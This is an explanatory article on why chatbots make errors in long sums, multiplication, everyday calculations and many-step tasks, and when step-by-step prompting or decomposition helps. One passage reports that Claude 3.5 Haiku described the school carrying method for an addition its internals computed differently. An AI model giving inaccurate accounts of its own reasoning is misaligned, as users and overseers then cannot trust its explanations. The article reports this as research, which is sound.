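# Why chatbots go wrong on long, numerical and unfamiliar problems, and when breaking the problem into steps helps

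## How a chatbot works through a problem

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini lets people converse with a large language model, a statistical model of text that a company has trained on a very large amount of writing. People use chatbots for calculations, puzzles, plans and proofs as well as for prose, with uneven results. The same model can complete a hard piece of mathematics and then get a long sum wrong, make a mistake partway through a series of simple steps, or give the well-known answer to a puzzle after someone has changed one of its conditions. Writing out intermediate steps or dividing the problem into smaller ones often prevents such errors, though neither method works on every problem. The way the model produces text explains both the errors and why these methods sometimes help.

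### Tokens, context and the work behind each token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, or one to three digits, and models differ in how they split numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study of how leading models add, that GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, with any shorter group at the end, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. Google's Gemini 2.5 models appear to take each digit separately. In GPT-5's scheme, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it, so 123 stands for 12.3 million in 12345678 but 123 thousand in 123456.

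Developers first train the model to predict text. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes how they hide the last word of a fragment, have the model predict it, and adjust the model when the prediction is wrong. The finished model generates a reply also by prediction. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the end of the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that the full sequence so far then goes back in as input before the model produces the next token. The question, any earlier conversation, and the model's own output so far make up its context.

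A transformer, the design behind most language models, runs its input once through a stack of layers to produce each new token. Each run is called a forward pass. The number of layers does not change with the difficulty of the question, so the token after "The capital of France is" gets the same stack as the token after "48,317 × 29,056 =". *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats the pass as a circuit of constant depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider, because the model processes more positions side by side, but does not make it deeper. The model adds depth only by producing a token and feeding it back in, so a reply of 500 tokens allows 500 passes in sequence.

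Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of Gemma 3, a family of models that Google publishes for anyone to run. They counted the longest chain of elementary operations in which each depends on the one before. One pass of the largest model allows at most 11,662 of these operations at its maximum text length, and one pass of the smallest allows at most 4,490. Text length has little effect, since doubling it adds 20 operations to the largest model's base of 11,322. The operations are single additions, multiplications and the like inside the network, and one layer uses many of them, so thousands of operations are not equivalent to thousands of steps of reasoning. Some experimental designs raise the limit. The looped transformers in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), for instance, run the same block of layers several times before they emit a token.

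In an ordinary transformer, text that the model has already written serves as working memory. Suppose a user asks for the final balance of an account after 300 deposits and withdrawals. If the model replies with a single number, it has only a few passes to work it out. If it writes down the balance after every transaction, each step requires only the latest balance and the next transaction, which are both in its context. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that because a transformer can re-examine its whole input, it can often track a changing value by looking up an earlier entry. This memory is imperfect, however. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that old information interferes with the retrieval of newer updates much more in language models than in people. In the account example, that would mean using a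 balance from twenty lines earlier instead of the latest one.

### Kinds of chatbot, and how to tell them apart

Some models answer at once, so the first tokens of the reply are the answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much models can do this way on 43 sets of questions, with no written reasoning allowed. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take a person about three minutes, according to the June 2026 LessWrong post announcing the study. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out, and a smaller part to what they can do in a single pass.

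A user can also ask the model to show intermediate steps before it answers, which is called step-by-step prompting. The steps appear in the reply itself and are called a chain of thought. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts early work in which a written scratchpad restored accuracy on multi-step arithmetic that models got wrong when they had to answer directly. Each token depends only on the text before it, so an explanation written after the answer cannot help produce it.

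A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked, because its developer has trained it to. A study by He and colleagues tested how far such models depend on the chain by erasing it just before the final answer. Open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Reasoning does not always require a separate model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its extended thinking mode as the same model with more time to reach an answer.

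Code execution lets a chatbot write a program, run it and use the output in its answer. The program does the arithmetic, so the model only has to write the right program and copy the result correctly. A chatbot can combine code execution with any amount of written reasoning.

A user can start to find out which of these is at work by checking the model menu. As of late November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users can choose Instant for fast replies or a thinking level from Medium upwards. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and cheaper model, with a Think option for harder questions. ChatGPT may switch to another model when someone reaches a usage limit, so users may need to check the menu again during a long session. In the Gemini app, users click the model name in the text box and pick Flash-Lite, Flash or Pro, according to Google's *Use Gemini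 Apps*. Android Authority (2026) reported in May that Google was adding a choice between standard and extended thinking.

The display gives a second clue. Claude shows a "Thinking" indicator with a timer, and an expandable summary of the chain of thought above the reply. Users cannot turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, but that does not guarantee a chain of thought for every question. Anthropic's developer guide, *Steering thinking*, explains that a simple factual question may go straight to an answer, that the wording of a request can affect this, and that thinking tends to diminish as a conversation grows longer. A missing trace is harder to interpret in ChatGPT. OpenAI noted in June 2026, when its menu offered GPT-5.5, that Instant could pass a request to the thinking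 model and show no trace if the reasoning was brief.

Code execution is easier to confirm. ChatGPT runs Python code for some data-analysis tasks, and the University of Maine System's guide to ChatGPT says users can view the code by selecting View Analysis when that option appears in a response. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* advises reviewing the code, its output and its assumptions before relying on the result. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* notes that Claude has an equivalent feature. The presence of code in a reply does not show that it ran, since a model can write a program and then generate its supposed output as ordinary text.

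### What a problem demands

Problems that defeat chatbots do so for different reasons, and it helps to separate four demands that a problem can make.

In an exact calculation, such as multiplying 4,817 by 3,962, a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong, whereas an essay can still be good with an odd word in it.

The account with 300 transactions is an example of a problem that is difficult because it has many steps. Each addition or subtraction is easy, but the chatbot has to get all of them right.

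Combining steps means using the result of one as the input to another. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a model that is told that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. To give the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father, the model has to identify the father and then look up his birth date. A model may be able to do each step separately and still fail to combine them.

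A problem is novel to the extent that it differs from the text on which the developer trained the model. The problems that cause difficulty are often close variants of famous ones. An example is a river-crossing puzzle in which the boat has room for everybody. Song and colleagues report that models often stick to patterns from training even when the context has changed.

A single request can combine all four demands. If a shopkeeper asks for the tax due on 200 invoices under a rule that came into force last month, the chatbot has to calculate exactly, do so many times, apply the rule correctly to each amount, and avoid reverting to the old rule. When the answer looks wrong, simplifying one thing at a time can help locate the problem. An error that disappears when the amounts are round probably came from the calculation, and one that disappears when the list is cut to five invoices probably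 came from its length.

### Planning, execution and dividing the work

Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out. For example, a model might be asked how much £1,250 will grow to in three years in a savings account that pays 4% a year, with the interest left in. The right plan is to multiply by 1.04 three times, which gives £1,300, then £1,352, then £1,406.08. A model that correctly adds 12% once gets £1,400, which is a planning error. If it has the right plan but writes the second balance as £1,325, it makes an execution error and ends up with £1,378. Someone who understands the problem can often spot a bad plan by reading the steps, but finding an execution error usually means redoing the work or having a program redo it.

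Step-by-step prompting leaves both planning and execution to the model. For example, the user asks in one prompt for the balance at the end of each year and then the final figure. Decomposition divides the problem into subproblems, which the user, or a program acting for the user, poses separately, using earlier results in later prompts. The user might first ask what £1,250 becomes after a year at 4%, then ask the same about £1,300, and so on. The planning happens outside these prompts, so the model has only one small calculation to do in each. Decomposition can also change what the model has in its context. In a single reply, every earlier line remains there, including any mistakes. Separate prompts remove those lines only if each one starts a new chat, because a follow-up question in the same conversation normally includes the earlier text.

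### Research proofs and plain addition

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the permanent. The permanent is a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, like the better-known determinant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the number of additions and multiplications needed for a determinant grows only as a fixed power of the table's size, while the proofs show that the permanent needs more than any fixed power. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Nine months earlier, Bie and colleagues had published a much simpler test. They asked leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer.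 Without tools, every model's accuracy fell significantly below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made errors at a noticeable rate even at 20 digits.

These results are compatible, first because they concern different models under different conditions. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude and fills a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. In the addition test, the models had to give one number. A faulty step in a Lean proof makes the computer's check fail, whereas nothing checked the sums before the models gave them. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually computed the sum with a short program, did far better than the models that couldn't run code. The instruction to write just the answer is probably not the main cause of the errors, since Bie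 and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that gave significantly better accuracy.

The tasks also differ, since a proof about every possible circuit does not depend on the sum of two particular hundred-digit numbers. Bie and colleagues point out that there is no inherent contradiction in a model that can prove theorems but cannot add. It sounds like a contradiction because people learn arithmetic first and build their mathematics on it.

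Findings of this kind become outdated within months. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison (2025)). Fourteen months later he was writing about the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Bie and colleagues did not run their addition test on GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2, which ChatGPT and Claude now offer. The test's error rates are still a good guide to the kinds of mistake to look for, but a current model may make those mistakes far less often.

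## Errors in arithmetic and how to recognise them

The wrong digits in a chatbot's long sums usually follow a pattern. Most of the wrong answers in the addition test by Bie and colleagues fit one of two mistakes that people also make on paper, misaligning the numbers or mishandling a carry. Each mistake leaves signs that a reader can look for without redoing the whole sum. Errors in multiplication are harder to spot. In everyday calculations, a wrong answer may be due more to rounding, or to how the chatbot interpreted the question, than to arithmetic.

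### Sums of up to 100 digits

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues published a test of six models without code execution. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers, which gave each model 10,000 sums. They marked the answers leniently, ignoring commas and accepting replies that gave the correct sum and then a different number. Accuracy fell with length, but not steadily. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, so a correct 40-digit sum does not guarantee that the same model will get a 30-digit one right.

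The errors were sorted by comparing each wrong answer with what misaligned digits or a wrong carry would have produced. The table shows how many of each model's wrong answers fit one or the other.

| Model | Digits per token | Wrong answers that fit one of the two slips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
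| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carrying errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the true sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. These proportions are shares of each model's wrong answers, so they don't measure how often it was wrong.

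### Misaligned digits

Adding two numbers on paper starts with writing one under the other, units below units and tens below tens. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the second number slips one place to the left, the sum becomes 555,555 + 1,234,560 = 1,790,115. If the first number slips instead, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006.

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum of this kind, with a shift of up to ten places in either direction. For the first slip above, any answer beginning 179011 would count. They did not require the later digits to match, because models tend to make further errors. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time, so very few of the matches can be coincidences.

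How far a model misaligns digits depends on how it splits numbers into tokens, and in these models the usual misalignment is one token wide. Gemini and Gemma, which treat each digit as a separate token, were typically out by one place. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 were most often out by three. GPT-4o uses three-digit tokens, and token counts from Anthropic's software are consistent with Claude Opus 4.1 doing the same.

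Tokens also help explain why GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so adding two nine-digit numbers means adding three pairs of three-digit blocks. An eight-digit number ends in a two-digit token, so when the model adds the last pair of blocks, it has to carry at 100 instead of 1,000 and account for the earlier blocks being two places further left instead of three. This probably explains the extra errors, although the test shows only that they are correlated with short tokens. The misalignment rate rose and fell in a three-digit cycle for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but Bie and colleagues found no such cycle in the models that read single digits.

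Models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall than models with three-digit tokens, so longer tokens may help as long as each one contains all three digits. Bie and colleagues also cite Singh and Strouse, who found that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced it to group digits from the right. A user can do the same by typing 12,345,678 instead of 12345678, so that the groups correspond to millions, thousands and units. It is less certain whether this still helps with newer models.

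### Carries at nine and ten

The same sum also shows the second kind of error. Working from the right, the columns of 555,555 + 123,456 go as follows:

| Column | Digits and incoming carry | Total | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 6 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 5 + 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 + 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 5 + 3 + 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 5 + 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
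| Hundred thousands | 5 + 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The hundreds column adds up to 10, just enough to carry, and the thousands column adds up to 9, just short of it. Bie and colleagues call these close carries. A model that misses the carry from the hundreds gives 678,011, and one that wrongly carries from the thousands gives 689,011. Either way, one digit is off by one and the rest are correct, whereas a misalignment can make nearly every digit wrong. Carrying errors were much more common next to columns that added up to 9 or 10 than elsewhere.

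Addition is difficult for a model partly because it writes its answer from left to right, while people add from right to left. By the time a person reaches the ten thousands column, they have already written down the carry from the thousands. The model has to write the 7 in 679,011 before any of the digits to its right. To get the 7 correct, it must work out that the thousands come to 9 and not 10. That depends on the carry from the hundreds, which in turn depends on the tens and units.

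*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes this mathematically. To find the carry into a digit, take the parts of both numbers that lie to the right of it, add them, and divide by the digit's place value. For the ten thousands digit, this gives (5,555 + 3,456) / 10,000 = 0.9011. The whole-number part is the carry, which here is 0. For the thousands digit it gives (555 + 456) / 1,000 = 1.011, so the carry is 1. The paper supposes that the model has only a noisy estimate of this value and rounds it down. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of the true value, the probability of a wrong carry is

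Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number and the second covers estimates that reach the next one.

Suppose σ is 0.05. The carry into the thousands digit, with a true value of 1.011, then goes wrong about 41% of the time. The carry into the ten thousands digit, at 0.9011, goes wrong about 2.4% of the time, and the carry into the hundred thousands digit, at 0.79, goes wrong only about once in 75,000 attempts. The close carries that Bie and colleagues counted are those where this value is within 0.1 of 1, because a column total of 9 puts it between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1.

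Bie and colleagues use a simpler model, in which every close carry has the same probability p of going wrong, independently of the others. A sum with n close carries is then right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.02 and there are 15 close carries, the probability is 0.98^15, or about 74%. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so 15 is typical of a 75-digit sum. A 25-digit sum has about five, which gives 90%, and a 100-digit sum has about 20, which gives 67%. The same multiplication applies to any long series of steps.

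One test of the formula used sums with exactly 15 close carries, with p set to match each chatbot's overall error rate. It measured how many close carries each chatbot got right before its first mistake. The results were often close to the prediction, most of all for Gemma 3 27B. Several chatbots, however, went wrong at the last close carry less often than predicted, which fits a general improvement in accuracy towards the end of the number.

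### How a model adds in a single pass

Two studies that looked inside models found that, at least for short sums, they use methods other than the one children learn at school. These errors would be rare if models reliably carried out the school method.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3, answered problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of the network did the arithmetic, they replaced some of a model's internal values during one problem with values recorded during another, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. A neuron is a single unit in the network whose output rises when its input fits some pattern. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers.

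Many of the patterns were simple. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the probability of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Each rule covers many problems, so the model is not memorising every answer, but no rule works out the result by itself as a proper procedure would. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It did not fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

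A method of this kind can fail on one problem and succeed on a similar one. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than when it got one right. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, contrary to Nikankin and colleagues' initial suspicion that too few rules covered those problems. The study covered only numbers that fit in one token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

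Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds numbers by combining partial answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows the model's internal activity as it adds 36 and 59. One path produced a rough total, near 92. Another worked out the last digit exactly, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

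When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but developed its actual method separately during training. The tracing technique captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so the model may also have been doing something the researchers did not see. But its explanation mentioned neither of the two paths they did find. A chatbot's explanation of an answer it has already given is therefore poor evidence of how it reached that answer, and a tidy explanation does not make the answer more likely to be right.

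An approximate total and an exact last digit are enough to determine a two-digit sum, but they leave the middle digits of a longer number uncertain, and many multiplication errors occur in those digits.

### Why multiplication is harder

When two numbers are added, each column contains one pair of digits, and the carry is never more than 1. Multiplication also combines digits from different columns. In 47 × 36, the units are 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 4. The tens are the sum of two products, 7 × 3 and 4 × 6, plus the carry, which makes 49. The tens digit is therefore 9, and the carry is again 4. The hundreds are 4 × 3 plus 4, or 16, so the answer is 1,692.

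For longer numbers, let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on. The total for column k of the answer is the sum of every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, plus the carry from the previous column. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products in its own column and a carry that depends on six more. The carries also get bigger. In 99 × 99, the tens column comes to 170, which carries 17 into the hundreds column.

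Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer model trained only on questions and answers got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better. Both learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit quickly, and the two-layer model later learned the third digit from the right. It never learned the four digits in between, which depend on the most products of pairs of digits.

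The same two-layer design reached 100% with different training. The examples at first included the intermediate products and running totals, which the researchers then removed a few tokens at a time until the model had to go straight from question to answer. In the trained model, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results, and the second layer retrieved the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. In another experiment, the researchers also trained the failing design to predict the running total behind each digit, and it reached 99%. Even a very small transformer can therefore represent a method that works for these products, although ordinary training on questions and answers did not produce one.

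These figures are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots than some accounts imply, because the under-1% result comes from models far smaller than any chatbot. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the study, says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. But Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after training on arithmetic, and note that some recent commercial models may solve such problems with tools.

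Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, concludes that multiplication is hard because the numbers are written in a line and processed in a fixed number of steps, not because it connects distant digits. Wei arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with only 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of at most six binary digits. By repeating that step, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 binary digits. A transformer given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger numbers. Chatbots read numbers in a line, so this result does not make multiplication in a single pass easier for them, but it does show that each step of long multiplication is simple.

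Larger models also become less accurate as multiplications require more digit-by-digit work. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models on 10,000 multiplications presented as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of digits that are not zero. For example, 47 × 36 scores 16, and so does 4,000 × 7,000, because six of its eight digits are zeros. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Accuracy fell sharply as the score rose and was often close to zero above 100. The models could read the numbers in every format more than 99% of the time, so a chatbot that gets a multiplication in a screenshot wrong has probably read the digits correctly and miscalculated.

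Bigger numbers make errors more likely, but the errors need not be large. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) examined the wrong answers that five small open models gave to 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The models had to answer directly, and they got between 25% and 61% right. The wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, differed from the true product by 1.1% on average.

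When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% if the model had been guessing. For 47 × 36, such an error might turn 1,692 into 1,672, which has the right length, first two digits and last digit, and is 1.2% too low. In the two highest columns, found only in the largest products, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were out by exactly one, which looks more like a carrying error.

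The odd-or-even pattern is not a dependable sign. It was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, although those models may have been too inaccurate for it to show. Bolton and colleagues also applied the noisy-carry model of addition to the products, but it did worse than assuming a constant error rate. Products without carries were still easier than products with many. A wrong product can be very close to the right one, so estimating its size will not always reveal the error.

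### Everyday calculations

Even older chatbots were usually right on short calculations. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave five chatbots 25 basic problems around the start of 2025, and the lowest score was 86%. They had already excluded three other models that scored below 80% in a preliminary test, so the figure describes the better chatbots of that time.

Practical questions add other difficulties, such as choosing a formula, converting units and rounding. *The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested five chatbots in October 2025 on 500 questions in subjects such as finance, health, physics and statistics. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63% correctly, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, ChatGPT with GPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Rounding or precision accounted for 34.7% of the errors, calculation for 33.4%, a wrong formula or method for 13.4%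 and a wrong assumption for 11.8%. Scores ranged from 60% to 83% in mathematics and unit conversion, but no chatbot reached 44% in physics.

One question was to find the balance after 18 months on $50,000 at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The correct answer is 50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)^78 = $53,892.27, which Gemini and Grok gave. ChatGPT gave $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45. The largest error is about $16, or 0.03% of the balance, so none of the wrong figures looks suspicious. Other errors were easier to catch. Gemini calculated the body mass index of a woman who weighs 180 pounds and is 5 feet 3 inches tall as 31.874, then rounded it to 31.8 instead of 31.9.

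The scores call for some caution. Four of the seven people who wrote the paper work for Omni Calculator, which runs a calculator website and has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly. The team wrote the questions to match the company's calculators, left out the most trivial ones, and accepted an answer only if it agreed with the calculator to the last displayed digit. They used the chatbots' official interfaces but do not say whether the chatbots could run code or did so, so the results cannot show how much of the failure is due to unaided arithmetic.

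Some of the answers that Herambourg and colleagues marked wrong could also be right under a different reading of the question. One question concerned a 35-year-old with $40,000 in savings who adds $500 a month until retirement at 67 and earns 7% a year, compounded annually. Omni's calculator gives $1,009,919.76, while Grok gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to a slip in growing the initial $40,000, but that slip amounts to only about $48, and the totals differ by more than $46,000. Omni's figure is correct if the saver pays in $6,000 at the end of each year, and Grok's is correct if the saver pays it in at the start. The question did not specify the timing. In another case, DeepSeek estimated a puppy's adult weight with a different rule of thumb from the one in Omni's calculator.

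ORCA's scores are for the free chatbots of late 2025, and companies have since released newer models. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial chatbots have improved at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations, but can still make mistakes.

Chatbots have also had trouble with the everyday task of comparing decimals. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey mainly of research from 2024 and 2025, gives the example of models stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Ni attributes this to the way models represent numerals as tokens. The digits after the decimal points are 11 and 9, and 11 is greater if both are read as whole numbers. The mistake matters most when a chatbot compares drug doses or prices, which often have different numbers of decimal places.

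### Signs of each error

A check called casting out nines finds any single digit that is out by one. It works by adding up the digits of a number, then the digits of the result, until only one digit is left. For 555,555 this gives 30 and then 3, and for 123,456 it gives 21 and then 3, so the digits of their sum should reduce to 3 + 3 = 6. The correct answer, 679,011, does reduce to 6. The check catches both of the carrying errors above, because 678,011 reduces to 5 and 689,011 to 7. It does not catch a misalignment with no other error, because shifting a number to the left only adds a zero, which leaves the digit sum unchanged. The misaligned answer 1,790,115 also reduces to 6, but a rough estimate shows that it is too large.

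Code execution avoids most calculation slips, but these signs are useful when a chatbot has answered without it:

- A misaligned sum usually starts with the wrong digits and may be the wrong length. If two numbers are equally long, adding their first three digits shows how the answer should begin. Here 555 + 123 = 678, so the sum must start with 678, or with 679 if there is a carry.
- A carrying error typically leaves one digit too high or too low by one, just to the left of a column that adds up to 9 or 10. The answer looks right at a glance, but it fails casting out nines.
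- A runaway answer is far too long. The sum of two positive whole numbers can have at most one digit more than the longer of them.
- A wrong product may have the right size and the right last digit but a mistake in the middle. Casting out nines also works for multiplication. The digits of 47 and 36 reduce to 2 and 9, and 2 × 9 = 18 reduces to 9. So does 1,692, but 1,672 reduces to 7.
- A rounding error often affects only the last digit shown. If the chatbot rounded too early, however, the final amount may be out by several dollars. Asking for the unrounded intermediate values can show where this happened.
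- A different assumption can change the answer by several per cent even though every line of the arithmetic is correct. Common causes are the timing of payments, the compounding period and the choice of formula.
- A mistaken comparison of decimals tends to favour the number with more digits after the point. Writing 9.9 as 9.90 makes it clear that 9.11 is smaller.

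## Errors that build up over many steps

The rule linking a long sum's accuracy to its number of close carries also gives a first estimate of accuracy on longer tasks, such as the account with 300 transactions. Language models often do worse than this estimate, partly because a mistake that stays in the context makes further mistakes more likely.

### Step accuracy and horizon length

Suppose a model does each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy. If p never changes and errors are independent, the model gets all t steps right with probability p^t. For the 300 transactions, a step accuracy of 99% gives a 5% chance of a correct final balance. At 99.9% the chance is 74%, and at 99.99% it is 97%.

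The horizon length H is the number of steps at which the chance of having made no error falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The table shows the approximate results for three values of s.

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of no error | Steps at 90% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
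| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and ten times the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), who derive the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor improvement, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693. The last column is the relevant one for users who need to rely on the answer. To be 99% sure of a 100-step calculation, they need a model that makes about one error in 10,000 steps.

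The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and their experiments show that step accuracy does not stay constant.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well models execute steps when no planning or knowledge is required. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39. The prompt explains the procedure and includes worked examples, so the model has nothing to plan and needs no facts from its training.

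The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. Qwen3-32B stayed accurate the longest, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, reaching that error rate would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though the task requires no extra knowledge.

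When tested on separate parts of the task, models looked up numbers almost perfectly over long series and added two numbers equally well. When they received each number directly and had to add it to a running total, accuracy slowly declined, though less than in the full task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is updating the total while also looking up numbers.

Models stay accurate for more steps when each step is easier. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), an October follow-up, tested the same Qwen3 models on keeping a written counter that went up by 1 each time. The models kept the counter accurately where they had failed to keep the running sum. However, inserting blocks of text into the conversation harmed their counting far more than their handling of the current item.

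### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-sum test, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline cannot come from one early mistake carried forward. It could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it.

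To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers in the chat history with artificial ones, a chosen proportion of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, only its length could lower accuracy. The smaller models still got worse, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the proportion of wrong answers rose, even for the largest models.

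Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar experiment on long written answers. Errors planted earlier in an answer lowered the accuracy of what came later, and length had a separate effect.

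Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct results may weaken these models' tendency to continue a pattern. They may also work on each new turn more independently because the software removes the thinking from earlier turns. Chain-of-thought prompting did not eliminate self-conditioning in the Gemma 3 models.

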